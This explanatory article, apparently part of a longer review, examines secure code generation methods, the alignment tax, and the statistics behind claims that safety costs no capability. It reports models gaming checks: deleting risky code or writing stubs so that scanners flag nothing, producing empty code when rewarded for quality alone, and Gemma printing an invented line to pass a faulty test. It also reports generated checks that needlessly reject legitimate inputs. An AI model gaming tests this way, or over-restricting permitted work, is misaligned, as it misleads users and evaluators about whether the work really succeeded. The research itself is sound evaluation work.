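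Besides avoidance, another possible reason is that SafeCoder damaged the model's C or Go without affecting its Python. The original evaluation would have missed that too, because HumanEval is entirely in Python, while most of CWEval's tasks are in other languages.

### Deleting the dangerous part

In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, which also appeared as *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) read the generated code to find out what had happened to it. They tested SVEN, SafeCoder and two methods that don't train the code-writing model, CodeGuard+ and PromSec. CodeGuard+ adds security advice to the prompt and restricts the tokens the model can choose. PromSec scans a program for flaws, repairs it, and has the model turn the repaired program into a new prompt, repeating this until the scanner finds no flaws.

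Dai and colleagues used over 2,300 Python tasks with functional tests and checked security with three static analysers. The table covers programs from BigCodeBench that worked and had no security warnings before the intervention. It shows how many of them no longer worked afterwards.

| Model | SVEN | SafeCoder | CodeGuard+ | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CodeLlama-7B** | 69% | 73% | 34% | 56% |
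| **Mistral-7B** | 72% | 84% | 9% | 62% |
| **DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite** | 59% | 28% | 40% | 70% |
| **Qwen2.5-Coder-7B** | 34% | 21% | 17% | 77% |
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo** | – | – | – | 31% |
| **GPT-4o** | – | – | – | 17% |

These programs had no detected flaw to repair, so breaking them brought no security gain. The net loss is smaller than it appears from the table, because other programs started to work. CodeGuard+ raised the overall functional scores of CodeLlama, Mistral and Qwen, although Dai and colleagues first had to correct the indentation of much of its output for CodeLlama and Mistral.

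They also read the DeepSeek programs that went from working but insecure to secure but not working. There were 183 of these across the four methods, and in 143 of them the risky code had disappeared. Eight more were nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated, and nine were unrelated to the task. In one case DeepSeek had to write a function that creates files containing random numbers. With CodeGuard+, it wrote only the import statements and the function's first line, which left nothing for a scanner to flag.

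Deletion can also make the conditional vulnerability rate misleadingly low. With PromSec, the share of GPT-4o's working programs that had a warning fell from 38% to 23%. But among all its programs, the share that worked without a warning also fell, from 37.7% to 35.6%, while the share that worked with a warning fell from 22.7% to 10.6%. This is what we would expect if PromSec mostly broke insecure programs instead of making them safe.

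The scanners made all four methods look better than they were. CodeQL, which SVEN's and SafeCoder's developers had relied on, rated nearly 100% of programs as secure, even those from the unmodified models. Dai and colleagues manually checked 44 of the programs that Mistral wrote with SVEN and found that 21 were vulnerable, of which CodeQL had caught two.

Tessa and colleagues found a similar contrast when they tested SafeCoder's CodeLlama-7B on 67 tasks, with ten attempts at each. CodeQL rated 64.8% of the expected programs as secure, but only 3.0% passed tests of both function and security. Another 37.0% did not run correctly. These figures show how misleading a scanner can be, but not how much the training reduced the model's ability to write working code. The comparison doesn't include the untrained CodeLlama-7B, which might have done almost as badly. The 3.0% is also uncertain, since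 the same paper gives 10.2% under a rule that should be stricter.

### Correcting the model only when necessary

Later researchers tried to avoid this damage by intervening less. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) refined the kind of steering described in the previous section. They trained a probe and computed a correction vector for each of nine CWE types. Before the model picks each token, the method runs the probes on the hidden state and adds a correction only if the matching probe predicts vulnerable code. It also weakens the corrections as the program gets longer, because many small corrections can add up and garble the output.

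The table shows how much these two precautions matter for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

| | Secure according to CodeQL | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| **No correction** | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| **Corrections at every token** | 81.7% | 77.0% |
| **Corrections that don't weaken** | 85.8% | 69.6% |
| **Both precautions** | 84.3% | 82.0% |

Without the two precautions, the model's code became more secure but worked less well, while with them it appeared to improve on both measures. The paper's summary reports gains of 8.9 points in security and 2.1 in function, but these come from different versions of the method. The version that gained 8.9 points in security solved only 1.3 percentage points more of HumanEval's 164 tasks, or about two tasks. On the 3B and 14B models from the same family, no version improved security by more than 1.2 points.

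Yu and colleagues suggest that function improved because buggy code is also more likely to be vulnerable, which is the just-bugs view. They cite two studies for this, but one of them, the Chromium study by Camilo and colleagues, found only a modest link between bugs and vulnerabilities. An improvement on HumanEval is also surprising, because corrections that apply only to vulnerable code should rarely affect its harmless puzzles.

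More importantly, Yu and colleagues again measured security and function on separate tasks. If their corrections made the model drop file operations, this would not show in the scores, just as it did not in SafeCoder's. The method needs testing on CWEval or a similar benchmark before its gains can count as evidence about whether writing secure code and writing working code are the same skill.

### Security advice and self-evaluation

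*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) did use CWEval, to compare several methods that give the model more information without changing the model itself. The simplest is *retrieval*, which searches the CWE catalogue for the five entries most similar to the task description and adds them to the prompt, together with a general instruction to write secure code. The paper's own method, SecGent, chooses the entries more carefully and also tests the program. The table shows func@1 and the conditional vulnerability rate (CVR), which is calculated from the paper's scores.

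| Model | func@1: plain prompt, retrieval, SecGent | CVR: plain prompt, retrieval, SecGent |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 4 26B** | 70.9%, 71.3%, 80.2% | 30%, 5%, 4% |
| **GPT-OSS 20B** | 74.1%, 73.9%, 85.7% | 28%, 5%, 7% |
| **Qwen2.5-Coder 14B** | 70.4%, 67.4%, 75.5% | 31%, 22%, 16% |
| **Qwen3-Coder 30B** | 76.5%, 65.4%, 77.0% | 29%, 13%, 14% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | 84.7%, 89.6%, 92.8% | 4%, 3%, 1% |

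Retrieval made the working programs of all four open-weight models safer, but the models' average func@1 fell from 73.0% to 69.5%. Most of that drop came from Qwen3-Coder. Unlike SafeCoder, retrieval was still worth using, because average func-sec@1 rose from 51.7% to 61.9%.

One of the JavaScript tasks shows how the advice can do harm. A function has to put user-supplied values in the header of a web response. With the plain prompt, Qwen3-Coder stored them unchecked, which allows response splitting. With retrieval, it added a check, but the check accepted only one language in the header that lists a visitor's preferred languages, so it rejected `en-US,en;q=0.9`, an ordinary value meaning "American English, or else any English". Four of the five programs written with retrieval were secure but failed the functional test for this reason. With SecGent, the model checked only for the line-break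 characters that make the attack possible, and four of five programs passed both the security and functional tests.

SecGent first has a model sketch an insecure solution to the task, then searches the CWE catalogue for weaknesses that resemble the sketch. Next, the model being tested writes a functional test and a security test, and then writes the program without seeing either test. If the program fails a test, the model gets the error message and up to two chances to repair the program. SecGent keeps a repair only if the program now passes a test it failed before and still passes any test it passed before. CWEval's own tests are used only for the final scoring.

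For GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Coder, SecGent's advantage over plain retrieval was that more of its programs worked, but the working programs were no safer. The repairs made 71 programs both functional and secure. Of these, 66 had not worked before, and many of those had not compiled. So part of the gain in function came from ordinary debugging, which would help even if security and function were entirely separate skills. A method with separate components for security and function can improve both, so a gain in both is not evidence for the just-bugs view.

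SecGent also uses more model calls than a single plain prompt, but extra attempts alone don't explain its results. On four of the five models, its func-sec@1 was higher than the plain prompt's func-sec@5.

The self-written tests can also be wrong. One required a folder-listing command to include the folder's own name in its output. Gemma's program was already correct and secure, but the model changed it to print an invented line so that it would pass the test. In all, 11 programs that had been both working and secure were no longer both after a repair.

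### Rewarding both properties in training

Training can include the same two requirements. In the earlier formula for test-based rewards, *s* was the share of programs with a security check, and *c* and *a* were the chances that programs with and without it pass the tests. Suppose training now rewards a program only if it passes the functional tests *and* a static analyser finds nothing wrong. If the analyser notices a missing check with probability *d* and never objects to a program that has one, the average reward is

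$$R=s\,c+(1-s)\,a\,(1-d).$$

Training makes the check more common whenever *c* is greater than *a*(1 − *d*), or

$$d>1-\frac{c}{a}.$$

If *c* is 0.90 and *a* is 0.95, as before, the analyser needs to detect only about one missing check in 19 to reverse the pressure against checks. But if it can't detect a type of flaw, *d* is 0 and the pressure against the check remains.

Rewarding only security would be much worse, because an empty program would receive the full reward. Kadam recounts that this happened during the development of REAL, a training method that rewards both quality and correctness. When the model was rewarded for quality alone, it produced empty code or only comments.

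Kadam also trained two Gemma 4 models with a reward for passing the tests without any analyser findings. To compare them with the untrained models, each model wrote four programs per task. A ranking step then chose one, dropping those that failed the example tests in the prompt and favouring those with the fewest warnings. The table shows the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

| | One attempt, untrained | Best of four, untrained | Best of four, trained |
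|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 4 31B, CWEval** | 49.5% | 55.4% | 56.2% |
| **Gemma 4 26B, CWEval** | 47.3% | 50.4% | 53.2% |
| **Gemma 4 31B, BaxBench** | 33.0% | 40.1% | 38.2% |
| **Gemma 4 26B, BaxBench** | 30.2% | 37.1% | 38.5% |

Once both versions had four attempts, training changed the scores by between −1.9 and +2.8 points, always within the margin of error. But on another set of tasks, the share of programs with a security warning fell clearly, from 36% to 28% for the larger model and from 38% to 29% for the smaller one. The models had become better at avoiding warnings, but Kadam's attack-based tests didn't show that their code was safer.

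The effect on function was also unclear. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, training lowered the larger model's score from 94.0% to 88.3% and raised the smaller one's from 86.4% to 92.9%. On programming contests held after the models' original training, neither model's score changed significantly. The combined reward avoided the collapse into empty code, but the results from these two models are not good evidence that it improves both security and function.

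The same pattern appeared when Kadam tested 29 published security methods on Gemma 4 31B. Compared with best-of-four sampling, 23 of them produced fewer programs that a rule-based detector flagged, but only six had a higher func-sec@1 on CWEval. Most of these differences were small enough that they could be due to chance.

### Why some methods cost more than others

The methods that do the most damage to functionality do not penalise broken code on the tasks where security matters. PromSec, for example, stops as soon as its scanner finds no flaws, even if the dangerous operation has simply been deleted. Kadam describes two repair methods that illustrate the difference a functional check can make. AutoSafeCoder reduced security warnings but lowered the share of HumanEval tasks solved from 90.9% to 87.8%. A method by Blyth and colleagues, which kept a revision only if it did no worse on a measure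 that included tests, raised the share of correct programs from 38.2% to 47.8%. However, the second method started from a much lower score, so it had much more room to improve.

Advice also has to fit the task. A plain search of the CWE catalogue returned the weakness that a CWEval task tests for in its top five results only 47% of the time, compared with 89% for SecGent's search. When Al Mamun and Uddin gave the models irrelevant advice about path traversal for a task about loading stored data, only four of 20 programs worked, compared with 15 without it. Examples may distract a model even more than descriptions. CodeGuarder, which adds vulnerable and repaired code from real projects to the prompt, lowered the open-weight models' average func@1 from 73.0% to 60.1% and left func-sec@1 almost unchanged.

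Attempts to make generated code safer often do less harm with stronger models. Retrieval raised both function and security for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and GPT-4o lost fewer secure, working programs to PromSec than any other model in the BigCodeBench comparison. SafeCoder also did far less damage to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B than to CodeLlama-7B, an older model of about the same size. A more capable model may be able to write a safe version of an operation that a weaker one would leave out or get wrong. This would also explain why a simple security reminder helped most of the capable models but did little for Llama 3.1.

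However, even strong models can produce fewer working programs when they are pushed to write safer code. CodeGuarder lowered Sonnet's func@1 from 84.7% to 72.8%. Al Mamun and Uddin also gave 48 of the tasks to Claude Code, an agent that used the same model and could run its own programs. Its func@1 was 94.2% when they asked only for working code and 88.8% when they asked for code that was both functional and secure. The agent's working programs became much safer, with the CVR falling from 8% to 1%, so func-sec@1 rose slightly, from 86.7% to 87.9%.

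### When a secure program should fail the test

A model's functional score can fall without the model becoming worse at programming, because a security check may correctly reject an input that a functional test expects the program to accept. Suppose a test gives the archive function an archive containing `../shared/logo.png` and expects the picture to end up in the neighbouring folder. The repaired function fails the test because it doesn't write the picture there. If strangers can supply archives, the test is wrong, but if they all come from the company's own build system, the check needlessly blocks the file.

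Security and function conflict only if no program can satisfy both. CWEval's reference solutions do, so any loss of function on its tasks is avoidable. In one Python task, the function has to list a folder's contents. With a prompt optimised on examples of secure code, GPT-OSS wrote five secure programs, but only one worked. One of the other four rejected every absolute path, including the legitimate `/tmp/reports`. With SecGent, all five programs were secure and worked, and none had this restriction.

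BigCodeBench offers no such guarantee, because its tasks were written to test function. In one task, a program has to run a backup script that the user provides and record when the script started and finished. Dai and colleagues count the line that runs the script as a vulnerability because the program doesn't check the script for malicious commands, but the task requires running it. A cautious program that accepted only scripts from a trusted folder would fail a functional test that put a harmless script elsewhere. A conflict like this may have affected some of the insecure programs that stopped working after an intervention.

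Such conflicts can't explain the losses in the table of programs that initially had no warnings, because the unmodified model had already written a program for each of those tasks that passed the functional tests and all three scanners.

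## What this means for claims that safety costs no capability

Developers are more willing to use a safety method if it doesn't make their model less useful, so papers on these methods often report little or no loss of capability. The strength of that evidence depends on how the trained property relates to the model's other abilities and on whether the tests could have detected a loss.

### The alignment tax

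The loss of capability from making a model safer is usually called the *alignment tax*. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) describe it as the concern that aligned models may be weaker than the originals. They tested a very mild intervention, a 4,600-word prompt of invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On HumanEval, the prompt made small code models worse but improved those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. They warned that stronger interventions might still reduce capability.

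Alignment training has reduced some capabilities. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to prefer. InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training into RLHF recovered much of the loss, but not all of it. Ouyang and colleagues were concerned about this loss, called an "alignment tax", because a high tax gives people a reason to use unaligned models.

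A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported "essentially no cost to performance" in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This was true only of their larger models; the small ones got worse on many tests. RLHF improved code models' performance on HumanEval, presumably because they learned to follow instructions better. But the training rewarded both helpfulness and harmlessness, so a gain from one could have hidden a loss from the other.

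*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that the alignment tax grew as the model's reward increased. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave the best compromise between the two.

### Recent results point both ways

The debate has since moved to models that reason at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers, using either short, direct refusals or longer reasoning examples from a dataset called SafeChain.

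| | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Before safety training** | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| **After direct refusals** | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| **After SafeChain** | 56.3% | 30.8% |

This result contradicts SafeChain, which reported gains on some reasoning tests. The size of the loss from SafeChain is uncertain, since one of the three tests has only 30 problems and the model's 10-point drop there is only three problems. The loss from direct refusals is far too large to be chance. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 91.6% to 48.8%.

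A second model lost only one point on a science test after SafeChain training, but its rate of harmful answers also fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A safety intervention can preserve capability because it has little effect overall. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety examples damage capability less when they resemble the model's own writing, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) turns this idea into a training method.

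*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) describes a way to largely avoid the tax while still training on direct refusals. The method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction limited to a few independent directions. One direction per weight matrix was enough. Three models became about as safe as with full training and kept most of their reasoning ability. On programming tests, the 14B model did slightly worse than before and the 7B model slightly better.

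Other methods still reduce capability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which changes what a model reads about AI during its original training, lowered average benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points, which the paper calls a "minimal" tax. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the tax in general as partly recoverable and sometimes negative, meaning that alignment can also improve performance. So the effect on capability is not the same for all safety training.

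### Four explanations for the same result

Suppose security training leaves a model's functional score unchanged. The meaning of that result depends on how security and function are related.

| Relationship | Expected cost | What an unchanged functional score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| **Security is ordinary correctness** | None, and function may improve | The training taught little general programming skill |
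| **They are separate but compatible** | Zero is possible | The method may have changed security alone |
| **They conflict** | Some loss of function | The tests missed the conflict, or security hardly improved |
| **The model avoids risky code** | A hidden loss | The tests contain little risky code |

If security is ordinary correctness, security training is training in programming, so we shouldn't expect it to reduce capability. But making code more secure without losing capability would be only weak evidence about safety goals unrelated to correctness, such as refusing harmful requests. Developers want to prevent a model from correctly answering a request for a weapon design. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 can help with weapon design and GPT-2 can't.

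Separate but compatible skills can improve independently. For example, a program can switch from DES to a modern cipher and its output remains just as useful. But training is not guaranteed to improve one skill without harming the other. A method may improve safety without reducing capability, but researchers have to demonstrate this for each method.

When safety and capability conflict, no method can make a model safer without making it less capable. Bai and colleagues trained models to score answers for either helpfulness or harmlessness, and each model did much worse than chance when tested on the other quality. The same details that make a bank robbery plan helpful also make it harmful. Such conflicts seem less common in code, although tasks like the backup script can create them.

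Avoidance is the most misleading case, as the retest of SafeCoder showed. Safety benchmarks outside programming can reward it too. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks models whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. Its main score is F1, which combines precision and recall. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of π and a recall of 1, so

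$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

With π = 0.527, the constant answer scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models. Those five could all tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent, which the constant answer can't do at all.

Several of these relationships can hold in the same model. Learning to check array bounds might make 3% more of its programs work, while a new tendency to avoid handling files makes 3% fewer work. The average would show no loss of capability, even though the model had become worse at an important kind of task.

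### Sharing can help or interfere

If a model uses the same internal machinery for security and function, a change that improves one is likely to affect the other, but could make it either better or worse.

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce some measure of error. The *gradient* of that error lists how quickly it would rise if each weight increased. Let *g*ₛ be the gradient for security errors and *g*_f the one for functional errors. A small training step of size η against *g*ₛ changes the functional error by approximately

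$$-\eta\,(g_f\cdot g_s).$$

Functional errors also fall if the two gradients point in similar directions, and rise if they point in opposing directions. If the gradients are at right angles, a small step has almost no effect on function.

For example, a model may use the same features whenever it builds a file path from a user's text. Training it to check the path could strengthen those features and help it handle unusual file names correctly, while training it to avoid such paths could weaken them and make it worse at all file handling.

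*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) tries to keep safety training from interfering with general abilities. It uses gradients from small sets of examples, such as reasoning and coding problems, to estimate which directions matter for those abilities, then keeps the safety updates at right angles to those directions. A strict version would also block updates that help both safety and general abilities, and it can't protect abilities that the examples don't cover.

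LoRA limits interference by restricting the number of directions in which the weights can change. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained all the weights, the changes in most layers spread over the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions, though refusal seemed to need only one. In their simplified mathematical model, damage to an existing ability grows with the number of unnecessary directions and shrinks as that ability becomes more complex. Secure coding may need more directions than refusal because different flaws need different repairs. SafeCoder also trained only a small set of added weights, but this didn't prevent its losses.

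Unchanged hidden states don't rule out a loss of capability either. *SafeSteer* (2026) compared a model's hidden states before and after safety training on 300 general prompts. The two sets overlapped almost entirely when reduced to two dimensions, which the paper presents as evidence of no alignment tax. But reducing the states to two dimensions can hide many differences, and general prompts may not reveal changes in how the model handles risky tasks.

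### When a safety score measures capability

The reverse mistake is to present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safetywashing* that many safety benchmarks make this easy because more capable models score higher on them anyway.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, common sense and medicine. They put all the benchmarks on the same scale and used *principal component analysis* to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, was each model's capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

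| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| **ETHICS** | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| **TruthfulQA** | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| **MT-Bench** | Gives good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| **Human jailbreaks** | Resists tricks for obtaining harmful answers | −0.31 |
| **Sycophancy** | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
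| **WMDP, cybersecurity** | Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −0.86 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The last row also counts against treating safety as one property, because knowing how attacks work may help a model write secure code but lowers its WMDP score.

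The choice of score can matter as much as the subject. The *Brier score*, which measures the squared error of a model's stated probabilities, had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy. *RMS calibration error*, which measures only how far stated confidence is from the actual success rate, had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score tracks accuracy more closely because it includes both calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate.

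Secure-code scores have a similar structure:

$$\text{func-sec@1}=\text{func@1}\times(1-\text{CVR}).$$

Func-sec@1 therefore resembles the Brier score. Its high correlation with programming-contest scores in Kadam's study would put it among the benchmarks that mostly track capability. The conditional vulnerability rate (CVR) is closer to RMS calibration error, because it leaves out the direct effect of writing more working code.

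The CVR may still correlate with capability. Among the four 2024 models that Peng and colleagues tested with and without a security reminder, a higher func@1 always came with a lower CVR. Among the five models that Al Mamun and Uddin tested, the rank correlation between func@1 and the share of working programs that were secure was 0.9.

But such small samples can easily mislead. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores in seven models, but it disappeared when they included 18. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 models had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation between general knowledge and another R-Judge measure, the share of safe records that a model recognises as safe, fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with 20.

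A single CVR also combines weaknesses that follow different trends. General progress seems likely to solve request forgery, but not log injection or out-of-bounds reads.

Readers raised other objections below *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that presents the *Safetywashing* results. One noted that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work, which could produce a correlation even if capability did nothing for safety. Researchers could also lower a correlation by choosing models with more safety interventions. A *Safetywashing* co-author agreed that the correlations aren't causal and depend on the choice of models, but defended them as a starting point for finding problems that scale won't fix.

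A safety score can follow capability closely even when the slope, meaning how much the score rises as capability improves, is small. In that case, a company couldn't pass off a more capable model as much safer, and a targeted repair could still make a large difference.

Even a correlation as high as 0.79 leaves about 38% of the variation in models' ranks unexplained, and a separate skill could account for some of it. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), which studied how well models identify what a user wants, found that 39% of the variation on two kinds of task was independent of capability. On a shopping task, 14 models were almost equally good at the work itself but differed nearly threefold in identifying what the user wanted.

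These correlations compare different models, while the claim that safety doesn't reduce capability is about how an intervention changes a single model. Taller people tend to weigh more, but gaining weight doesn't make a person taller. Similarly, models that program better may write safer code even if security training doesn't improve their programming.

### What a no-cost claim needs

*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax for reasoning models in terms of such a before-and-after comparison. If *J*(θ₀) is the original model's performance and *J*(θ) its performance after safety training, the change is

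$$\Delta=J(\theta)-J(\theta_0).$$

There is a tax if Δ is negative. The result depends on which tasks *J* covers and how precisely researchers measure Δ.

Functional tests of secure code generation should include the tasks used in the security tests, because separate tests missed SafeCoder's loss of capability. Researchers should also report how much security improved, because an intervention that changes nothing will also show no loss of capability.

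Researchers need to run the same tests on the original model under the same conditions. Askell and colleagues found that formatting details changed the score on one language test by much more than their alignment prompt did. A third copy of the model, trained for equally long on ordinary programs, would help separate the effect of the security examples from that of further training.

Safety training may also weaken abilities that the tests leave out. *EpiCaR* (2026) recounts an argument that alignment has mixed effects on capability but consistently makes models overconfident. Anyone who claims that safety doesn't reduce capability should therefore name the abilities researchers measured, especially since training on insecure code can change a model's behaviour far outside programming.

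Finally, researchers must decide how large a loss they would accept before they see the results. Otherwise, they can always choose a limit that the results meet. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that a non-significant difference does not show that two results are equal, because the test may have been too small to detect a real difference. If the acceptable loss is 2 points, the whole 95% confidence interval for Δ should lie above −2.

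A difference can be statistically significant and still be small enough to accept. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether different ways of running a model changed its safety scores, and found one such difference. But only four of the 12 comparisons it examined on individual benchmarks were precise and close enough to count as equivalent within 2 points.

### How 164 problems can hide a large loss

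HumanEval has 164 problems. Suppose a model solves about half of them, with one attempt at each. As Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{164}}\approx 3.9\text{ points}.$$

To compare two models as if they had taken separate tests, we multiply by √2 to allow for chance in both scores, and by 1.96 for a 95% margin:

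$$1.96\times\sqrt{2}\times 3.9\approx 11\text{ points}.$$

If safety training lowers the score from 50% to 40%, the model solves about 16 fewer problems, yet the loss is "not significant" by this test. Checking only whether the score fell is no more reliable, because if the true loss were 2 points, the trained model would still score at least as high as the original about 36% of the time by chance.

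*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on human preferences, and its HumanEval score fell from 66.46% to 62.80%, a loss of six problems. The unpaired 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 7, so HumanEval alone doesn't show whether the model got worse at programming. The average across all five of the paper's capability tests fell by 5.35 points.

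### Comparing the same problems

Both versions of a model normally attempt the same problems, so a *paired* test can use the results for each one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this approach. Let *l* be the number of problems that only the original model solves, *g* the number that only the trained model solves, and *N* the total. The change is (*g* − *l*)/*N*, and its standard error is about

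$$\frac{\sqrt{\,l+g-(g-l)^2/N\,}}{N}.$$

Suppose the original model solves 82 of the 164 problems and the trained model solves 74, a loss of 4.9 percentage points. The uncertainty in that loss depends on how many individual results changed.

| Problems lost | Problems gained | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 37 | −15.7 to +5.9 |
| 14 | 6 | −10.2 to +0.4 |
| 8 | 0 | −8.2 to −1.6 |

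In the top row, the two models agree no more often than chance, so pairing doesn't help. In the bottom row, the same overall loss is statistically significant. The paired results also show which problems the model can no longer solve, which could reveal that it has started to avoid files or databases.

Changes in both directions are common. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited claims of "negligible degradation" in compressed models. These claims raise the same statistical problem as claims that making a model safer barely reduces its capability. Across 1,707 comparisons, the typical share of questions whose result changed was about five times the typical net change in accuracy.

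### Repeating the answers and the training

Running each model several times per problem reduces the noise from its random choices. If *K* is the number of answers per problem, the variance of the measured change is roughly

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{problems}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{K}\right).$$

The first term reflects real differences in how the training affects each problem, and the second reflects luck in the answers. More answers shrink only the second term, while more problems shrink both. Wang gives these typical margins for HumanEval:

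| Comparison | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| **Unpaired, one answer** | 11 points |
| **Unpaired, averaged answers** | 8 points |
| **Paired, one answer** | 8 points |
| **Paired, averaged answers** | 2–4 points |

Proving that a loss is small takes more data than these margins suggest. Suppose that training has no average effect but changes the result on 10% of problems, and researchers want an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 2 points. With one answer per problem, they need about

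$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.10}{0.02^2}\approx 1{,}960\text{ problems}.$$

One case in the audit of compressed models required 2,730 questions, nearly three times as many as the developers had used. By the same calculation, CWEval's 119 tasks could rule out only losses of about 8 points or more. The true threshold is probably higher, because many of those tasks are versions of one another in different programming languages. Repeated answers can help a good deal, but showing convincingly that the loss is below 2 points would probably require a larger benchmark.

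Even a test that collects many answers to many problems measures only one trained copy of a model. Training the same model again, with the examples in a different order, can produce a copy with different abilities. *Alignment Pretraining* didn't have the budget for enough runs to measure this variation. The variation might also help explain why Kadam's combined reward raised one Gemma model's HumanEval+ score and lowered the other's. To show that a *method* doesn't reduce capability, researchers need to repeat the training as well as the test.
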